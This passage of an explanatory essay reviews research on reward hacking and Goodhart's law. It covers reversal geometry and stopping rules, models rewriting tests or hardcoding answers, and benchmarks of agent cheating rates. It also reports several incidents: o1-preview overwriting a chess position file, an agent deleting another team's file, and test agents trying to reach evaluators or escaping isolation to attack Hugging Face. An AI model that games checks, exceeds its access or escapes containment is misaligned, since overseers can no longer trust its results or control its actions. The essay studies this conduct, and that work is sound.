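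Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's choices with a trusted agent's. The best detector varied with the proxy, and none was reliable for all of them.

### Why the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of reversals. Their setting has a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

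η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Together, the frequencies η(s, a) form a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so a reward function R defines a direction in that space, and policies further along that direction earn more.

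The achievable points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A policy reaches a face when it stops taking some action in some state, because the frequency of that action can't fall below zero. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees and the policy starts away from any face, moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches its first face, it can't go through, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

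A person walking in a walled field illustrates the idea in two dimensions. The proxy increases fastest due north, and the true reward increases fastest 30 degrees west of north. Each metre walked north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.87 to the true reward. The walker goes north until they reach a wall, then follows it.

| Direction of the wall | Proxy gain per metre | True gain per metre |
|---|---|---|
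| 50° east of north | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 70° east of north | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| 70° west of north | 0.34 | 0.77 |

Only the middle wall causes a reversal. But a walker who keeps going will usually meet several walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. Later stretches point further from north, which makes a reversal more likely as optimisation continues.

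On this account the true reward never jumps, but its rate of change can flip from positive to negative at a single point. The reward rises in a straight line until the first wall, and measuring it before then, however precisely, doesn't reveal where the wall is or which way it runs.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often reversals happen by optimising proxy rewards in small grid worlds, branching trees and random environments. The proxies ranged from close copies of the true reward to unrelated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, though most of the falls were small. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, the true reward fell further and tended to peak sooner. Agents that gave little weight to future rewards were less affected. The 19.3% depends on the mixture of proxies in the experiment, so the rate in real training could be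 much higher or lower.

### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop. The developer supplies θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (the proxy's maximum gain per unit of distance)

If the path now runs at an angle φ from the proxy's direction, then in the worst case the true reward lies a further θ away on the other side. The true gain is then proportional to cos(φ + θ), which becomes negative once φ exceeds 90° − θ, or equivalently once cos φ drops below sin θ. As long as θ is an upper bound, stopping at that point prevents any decline in the true reward.

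In the walled field θ is 30 degrees, so the rule stops the walker when the proxy's gain per metre falls below 0.5. The rule lets the walker follow the first wall and stops it at the second, which prevents the reversal there. It also stops the walker at the third wall, where continuing would have been very worthwhile, because the proxy gains 0.34 per metre at both walls and the rule depends only on that gain.

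In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every reversal. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in a grid world with a cliff along one edge, though in half of the random environments the loss was about 0.1% or less. If the developer's θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

A developer with access to a slow but accurate judge can do better. Each time the rule stops optimisation, the developer collects more judgements, uses them to correct the proxy, tightens θ and continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the corrections keep improving, this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward without that reward declining along the way, although the proxy is no longer fixed.

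### How a rare exploit takes over

In a language model, the turn often happens as one exploit spreads from almost none of the model's outputs to most of them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment to observe this. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, for example 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. The model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can make.

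Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters went straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. The other six mostly got better at the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

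After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But under reinforcement learning with the same proxy as before, several models that had not exploited it in the past began to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data and repeated the run, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

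Llama 3.1 8B had the same contaminated training but never started using the exploit. Before reinforcement learning, both it and the model that later reached 96% had hacking rates close to zero, so their behaviour under weak optimisation didn't distinguish them. When fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, three smaller models started cheating earlier if 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks than if 5% were.

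Part of the suddenness comes from how people measure hacking. Suppose each training step raises the odds of a hack by 10%, starting from one hack in a thousand attempts. The hacking rate reaches 1% after 24 steps, 10% after 49, 50% after 73 and 90% after 96. Someone who reads 20 attempts at step 24 will probably find no hacks, but fifty steps later most attempts are hacks. The odds grow at a constant rate, so someone who measured them accurately early on could in principle forecast the rise.

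Measuring such rare behaviour is hard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text chosen to make exploits more likely, then corrected its estimates of the exploit rate for that increase. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

The growth rate also varies. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had settled into solving problems honestly went back to hacking sooner when they received less reward for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but Llama 3.2 3B did. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained against graders with different biases exploited a bias towards a certain tone or vocabulary earlier than a bias towards answers that praise themselves.

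### Predicting the onset before training

Forecasting when hacking will become common requires both the initial hacking rate and the dynamics of training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Runs with a higher initial hacking rate didn't necessarily reach onset earlier. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing, which also varied by chance between runs with the same settings.

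For each problem, the simulator tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, instead of the model's billions of parameters. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then shifts the probabilities for those problems and others by amounts learned from real runs. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible onset times.

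Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict eight unseen training set-ups for a 4B model. The median predicted onset of hacking was off by 11.3%. Running each set-up five times and using the results to predict five more runs gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the set-ups well, with a correlation of 0.85, though that figure is fairly uncertain because there were only eight set-ups. When they used it to choose the order of the training problems, the real runs lasted 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

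This is the best evidence so far that a turn can be predicted from weaker optimisation. It depends on a detector that recognises the hacks, and on reference runs that use problems from the same pool.

### A signal inside the model

Another approach is to look for changes in what a model has learned that appear before its behaviour changes. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained several models on competition programming problems. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, one of which accepts an object programmed to count as equal to anything. The true score came from a complete test suite that was not used in training.

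At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the proxy tests would accept it, and what gap in the tests would explain that. Two other AI models rated the replies from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of known hacks for which each of the three replies was rated at least 4.

The main results come from a 14B model.

| Approximate step | Event |
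|---|---|
| 27 | The model starts to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones |
| 47 | It starts to predict what the proxy tests accept |
| 100 | The true success rate peaks at 49% |
| 103 | The model starts to identify exploitable gaps |
| 124 | The combined score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins, at 25% of attempts or more |

The combined score gives about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking, and it helps predict hacking even when the current hacking rate is low. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 37% if the combined score was high and 5% if it was low. The model's written reasoning was a less complete guide, because it omitted about a third of the exploit recognition that direct questions revealed.

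The combined score gave 40 steps' warning of blatant cheating, but by the time it passed 0.35, the true success rate had already been falling for more than 20 steps. The model had begun to favour solutions that passed the proxy tests but only some of the full tests. Beigi and colleagues don't count these solutions as hacks. The two abilities that appeared earlier, at steps 27 and 47, are hard to use as alarms because an honest programmer needs them too. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the 40-step lead still needs testing on new runs.

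The score did detect something that the model's behaviour alone would not have shown. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but its combined score hardly moved. After 80 steps they switched it back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Suppressing the corresponding directions in the model's internal activity reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected its ordinary coding ability, which suggests that the knowledge helps cause the hacking.

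### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can see the turn coming. They start from the premises that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because its size, data and training time are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developer wanted. They cite the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, in which the effect of strong optimisation depends on whether the error has a heavier tail than the true goal. They argue that nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. They think harm is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, and that for systems acting on their own it could mean an irreversible loss of human control. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

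People can judge things they can't define, so they may be able to know the error even when nobody can write the goal down. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had no formula for a good summary, but their judgements showed that heavier optimisation was making the summaries worse.

The emphasis on tails is also too narrow. In *Countdown-Code* both rewards are either 0 or 1, so the error is bounded and has no heavy tail. The true reward still collapsed in some models, because an answer with a true reward of 0 could receive a proxy reward of 1. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

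Their central claim is harder to dismiss, because every method that might locate the turn depends on some prior knowledge of the error.

| Method | What the developer must already know |
|---|---|
| Fitting a curve to early results | The true score at several strengths, and the right shape of curve |
| The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues | An upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward |
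| The KL budget of Aouad and colleagues, which grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons | How widely the comparisons apply, and that the proxy doesn't overrate answers they don't cover |
| The simulator of Deng and colleagues | How to detect the hacks, and how they spread in earlier runs |
| The questions of Beigi and colleagues | Examples of working exploits, and a full test to identify them |

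A developer who estimates the angle from a sample of expert judgements can miss a rare but large error, even though the angle looks like the most modest requirement. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of state and action, with true rewards of about the same size, and the proxy is exactly right except for one combination that it overrates by ten times that size. The angle is then about 6 degrees. An expert who checks 100 combinations at random has a 1% chance of including the faulty one. In the other 99% of cases the estimate is zero degrees, and with θ set to zero the rule never stops the optimiser before it reaches the proxy's maximum. A cautious developer would add a margin, but the sample doesn't show how large it should be.

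The simulator and the questions involve known exploits, and for those the strong form of Maier and colleagues' claim is wrong. Deng and colleagues predicted the onset before the run began. They could do this because they had observed the failure repeatedly on a small scale, which they could do safely with a 0.6B model on programming exercises. There would be no such runs to learn from if no small model could carry out the exploit. Pan and colleagues' smaller networks never showed the stopped car, for example, and the options in Arbital's examples appear only with greater capability.

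Maier and colleagues' proposed limit has the same problem. They suggest stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin before the breaking point, or restricting the size of the model. But nobody can tell whether a given limit is safe, too loose or needlessly strict without some idea of where the breaking point is. A developer could avoid the problem by refusing to optimise beyond the strength at which people have directly checked the results. That limit requires no forecast, although extending it requires checking results at a strength nobody has tried.

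## Do more capable AI agents exploit their objectives more?

Whenever developers release a more capable agent, they move to an untested strength of optimisation. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and editing files. In 2026 several research groups gave a range of agents the same tasks and the same automatic checks, and measured how often each agent exploited the checks. Their findings seem to conflict. Stronger models exploited the checks less often in one study, models with more reinforcement learning exploited them more often in others, and a British government institute found no clear trend with capability.

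Much of the conflict comes from treating general capability, reinforcement learning, amount of search and length of task as the same thing. Reinforcement learning often raises capability, but it can also reinforce cheating that scored well in training. A longer task doesn't make the optimiser stronger, but developers give stronger agents longer tasks, so task length and optimiser strength tend to increase together.

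### Passing the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task the agent received a written specification and a set of tests that it could run while it worked. Each visible test checks one feature. A hidden set of tests checks the same features in combination, as real users would use them. In a database, for example, some visible tests check that the program can join two tables and others that it can group rows, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The specification already demands this, and a reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

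Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. More capable models therefore appear to exploit their objective less.

However, if every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap between a model's visible and hidden pass rates is close to the share of hidden tests it fails. If two agents each pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 90% of the hidden tests and the other 50%, their gaps are 8 and 48 points. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is then close to finding that they write better programs, and the weaker agent may not have exploited the visible tests any more than the stronger one did.

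Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece of code that couldn't use the results of the others. One such database program passed every visible test but 35% of the hidden ones. A hurried human programmer could write the same program without meaning to cheat. Zhao and colleagues agree that this isn't deliberate reward hacking, although it counts towards the gap.

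Whether an agent exploited the tests or just couldn't combine features may not matter to a user who needs a working database, but it matters more for predicting what further optimisation will do. An agent that can't combine features will usually still improve the program as it passes more visible tests, but by less than the score suggests, which is called a shortfall here. An exploit can cause a reversal, where the program gets worse as its score rises. This happened in one run where the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure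 selected it because its visible score was higher.

Zhao and colleagues also added combined features to the visible tests. This changes the proxy, so it isn't direct evidence about optimisation strength, but it helps to show whether agents were unable to combine features or just had no incentive to. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could combine the features once doing so raised its score. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, probably because the agents found those combinations too difficult.

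### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Looking at what agents do, rather than how good their programs are, removes some of this ambiguity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Every task has an honest solution, but the environment also contains shortcuts, such as stray information that gives away an answer or a check that passes even if the work wasn't done. Fixed rules flag any run whose log of commands and files shows the agent taking a shortcut, so a run can count as an exploit even if its answer is correct. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, and found exploits in 47 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones.

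| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never exploited a shortcut and the other did so in about one in eight runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

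The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity tests that ask a model to break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate neither rose nor fell clearly with capability. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a great deal. The rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted attempts may have missed some. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to notice, actual cheating could rise with capability even if detected cheating does not.

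### What reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from the base model. In Thaman's results, V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9% of the time, although the samples are small. Thaman's confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, so V3 took a shortcut roughly twice and R1-Zero about 38 times.

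The difference between 2 and 38 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of work is less reliable. Each type has about 70 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%, yet Thaman reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for all four types.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because R1-Zero and V3 differ in all their training after the initial stage. R1-Zero wasn't trained on the examples of good answers that V3 learned from, and those examples may have discouraged shortcuts. Thaman points out that other companies' models follow the same pattern. OpenAI's rate, for instance, rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.0% against 3.9%), and this fits the pattern only because Thaman classes the older model as the one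 in which reinforcement learning played the larger part.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models. In each pair, a developer had produced one model by training the other further, mainly with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The paper tests each pair in eight settings where the model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. For example, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

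The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. With increases of that size, a model that had cheated in 10% of cases would now cheat in 13% to 27%. The smallest increase was in the one pair whose starting model had already learned to imitate other reasoning models' written reasoning. Exploits roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43% elsewhere, which makes sense if the training was mostly mathematics and programming.

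Some of the increase reflects capability, because in the more complicated settings the starting models sometimes made too little progress to have any chance of cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models learned to cheat because exploits earned a reward in training, or because training them to reason towards a high score has this effect even without such exploits. Better training tasks would remove the first cause but might not remove the second. Reinforcement learning on an exploitable check also doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on their number puzzles never learned to cheat.

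Size and reinforcement learning had opposite effects in a study of models that process images as well as text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models from one family, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. The crudest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model judged the results.

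| Parameters | Responses judged to be hacks, crude reward | Responses judged to be hacks, better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The better reward also compared the response with a reference answer. Larger models hacked less under both rewards. But with the crude reward, the judge considered 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than the ones the model gave before reinforcement learning. A count of hacks alone would not have shown most of this decline. With the better reward, the share of worse responses was 26.4%, and the average response improved slightly.

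Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures rather than just preserving old ones. Responses that earned more reward after reinforcement learning than before it were hacks even more often than responses in general. Quality also fell below that of the starting model, which is more direct evidence that training created failures. In the smallest model, quality fell steadily as the crude reward rose. The crude reward was a poor guide to quality from the start, so this is a case of harm from optimisation, but not of a proxy that works until it is optimised too strongly.

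The training algorithm also affected the rate of hacking. In a stress test that rewarded a single stock refusal, the 8-billion-parameter model's hacking rate ranged from 45.5% with one common algorithm to about two thirds with another. "More reinforcement learning" therefore isn't a single quantity, even when the reward and the starting model are the same. The study covers only one family of models, and the judge belongs to that family too, so it could overlook the same things they do.

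### Longer tasks and harder ones

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Program size is only a rough guide to any single case, because it accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The visible tests were also a poorer proxy on the larger tasks. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, about one test for every 100 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, about one for every 840. A kernel is harder to write than a parser, and the tests cover much less of it, so the wider gap could come from the difficulty, the thinner coverage or the length itself.

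Thaman varied task length by linking up to seven steps into a chain. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, higher for four, and rose sharply at five. But in every kind of work, the fifth step is also the first whose result the agent can't check. Thaman thinks this explains the jump. If so, the jump is better evidence about the effect of unverifiable work than about the effect of length.

Thaman got a clearer result by keeping the shortcuts the same and making the honest work harder, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and added awkward cases. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23, and all 13 models exploited shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although a change as small as 1.2 points in a single model could be chance.

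Greater capability can either increase or reduce cheating, partly because a more capable agent solves more tasks honestly but is also better at finding a way around the ones it can't solve. Suppose that agents cheat only when an honest attempt fails and they find a shortcut. On an easy task, a weak agent fails 40% of the time and finds a shortcut in a quarter of those cases, so it cheats in 10% of runs. A strong agent fails 10% of the time and finds a shortcut in four fifths of those cases, so it cheats in 8%. On a harder task, the weak agent fails 95% of the time and the strong one 60%. If they find shortcuts at the same rates as before, the weak agent cheats in about 24% of runs and the strong agent in 48%. A tester who used only the easy task would conclude that capability reduces cheating, even though it increases cheating on the harder task.

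Real agents don't always try the honest route first. In the reasoning Thaman could read, models often called a shortcut the efficient choice before they had attempted the work. But agents do seem to persist when a task is impossible. A configuration error once made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve, and the model being tested even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, though it did no damage.

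### More attempts and more thinking

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, longer searches did not close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests. The typical gap stayed above zero at every stage, and for two of the three coding tools it grew late in the search. The worst gaps often grew too. This suggests that stopping too early was not the only reason agents produced weak programs. No search strategy was best for every tool.

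The gap between the visible and hidden scores can grow even when more search improves the program. If the visible score rises from 60% to 98% and the hidden score rises from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 28, but the program is still much better. More search clearly harmed the compiler that turned into a table of stored answers, because its hidden score fell. For the other runs, the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the hidden score fell or only lagged behind the visible one.

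Letting a model think for longer is another form of search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, and all six exploited their instructions more overall at high effort. The effect was small, with overlapping error bars for three models, and every model had at least one setting in which more thinking reduced exploitation. Thinking can uncover an exploit, but it can also give the model a chance to reconsider using it. The two Claude models in the comparison exploited their instructions at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

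Developers also increase search by running many agents at once. As with best-of-n, a larger group is more likely to produce a rare cheat. Unlike best-of-n candidates, agents that share their work can copy that cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

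### The same model in different surroundings

Vaid's agents changed their behaviour between the first round and the next because of what they had seen. They had not been retrained or become more capable. Other changes to an agent's surroundings affect behaviour nearly as much, so it is risky to treat an exploit rate as a fixed property of a model.

Thaman tightened the test environment by restricting access to files, verifying each step and protecting the parts that did the scoring. These changes narrowed the option set without changing the optimiser. The exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents evidently didn't need the exploits to do the work. The fall covers only the exploits that current models find, and Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler ones.

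Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, but each model made only 23 attempts per set of instructions, so some of those increases may be noise.

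### How often current models cheat

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, adds figures for the models with the highest rates.

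| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. These rates aren't comparable with Thaman's, because Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating. For example, it counts the case of an agent that had to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using, although the agent didn't tamper with any score.

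Later models from two of the developers cheat much less than their earlier ones. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. These rates should have risen if greater capability were enough to make agents exploit their objectives more. But the drop doesn't show that greater capability reduces cheating, because developers also change the training tasks between releases, repair checks that earlier models exploited and train models specifically not to cheat. Any of these changes could lower the rate by itself. Similarly, Grok's high rate doesn't establish that too much optimisation caused it.

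Danger can also grow while the rate of cheating falls, because the tests count how often a model cheats and not how much harm it does. AISI warns that more capable models may find exploits that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. One serious incident could matter more than thousands of falsely completed office tasks. For example, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

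In these comparisons, changing how a model is trained has large effects on exploitation, in both directions, while giving the same model more search or more time to think has smaller and less consistent effects. This fits the reward-model experiments, in which larger policies didn't reliably overoptimise more, and it suggests that what training rewards matters more than how strong the resulting model is. But reinforcement learning is also a way of optimising harder, and existing comparisons between finished models can't separate the effect of how much of it a model had from the effect of what it rewarded. To separate them, a developer would have to save copies of one model throughout a training run with an unchanged reward, then test every copy on the same unfamiliar tasks and record how often it could solve them honestly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared only the start and end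 of such training, so their results don't show whether exploitation rises smoothly or jumps in between.

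## When does more optimisation simply give more of what was wanted?

An agent can cheat at programming because passing a set of tests is not the same as writing a good program. For some tasks, the score nearly matches the goal, and optimising it more strongly has mostly produced more of what people wanted.

### Winning at a board game

The rules of Go determine who has won, so developers can reward a program for exactly what they want it to do. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no human games to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, which learned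 chess in the same way, won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

Some of the winning moves surprised experts. In the second game against Lee in 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was one it estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

A method is surprising when it differs from what people expected, and harmful when it lowers the true objective. One can check whether a surprising method is harmful by describing the whole outcome to the designer and asking whether they would reject it. Alice would reject Bob's private jet once she heard the whole plan. AlphaGo's designers had no reason to reject move 37, because they wanted only a win by legal moves.

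AlphaGo's play would have disappointed a sponsor whose true objective was to win by large margins. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so when it was ahead it often played safe moves that gave up points. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point.

Whether more optimisation gives more of what was wanted also depends on which actions are available. AlphaGo could choose only legal moves. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told language models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by overwriting the file that stored the position.

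Even legal moves can exploit the scoring. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat the Go program KataGo. One opponent got KataGo to end the game early and won under the strict scoring rules that computers use, although human players would have given KataGo the win. Another won under both computer and human rules by capturing large groups of KataGo's stones.

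### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a similar kind of score for much harder problems. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. A computer checks every step and rejects any argument with a gap, however persuasive it looks.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

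OpenAI intensified its search partway through. It had started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier ones. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the search. These changes made a proof more likely without making a false one more likely to pass the check.

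An exact check matters more when the problem is harder. Suppose that one attempt in a million is a correct proof, and that a careless checker also accepts one wrong attempt in 100,000. It will accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one, and more attempts won't improve that ratio. With an exact checker, every accepted proof is correct, and more attempts only raise the chance of finding one.

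Lean can't confirm that the statement it checks is the one people had in mind. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) said a Lean proof is more likely to fail because the problem statement was coded wrongly than because of a bug in Lean itself. A contradictory definition would be worst, because anything follows from a contradiction. Another reader suspected that a swarm of unchecked agents might find and exploit a bug that ordinary users never encounter. Either kind of error could make an exact check exploitable. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can inspect the statement closely and let the computer check the proof.

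The choice of statement can matter even when it is coded correctly. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the statements in which the flow stays smooth, and other groups the statements in which it breaks down. The proof establishes a statement that allows a smooth outside force on the fluid. That solves the official problem, but someone who wanted to know about a fluid with no outside force would need a different proof.

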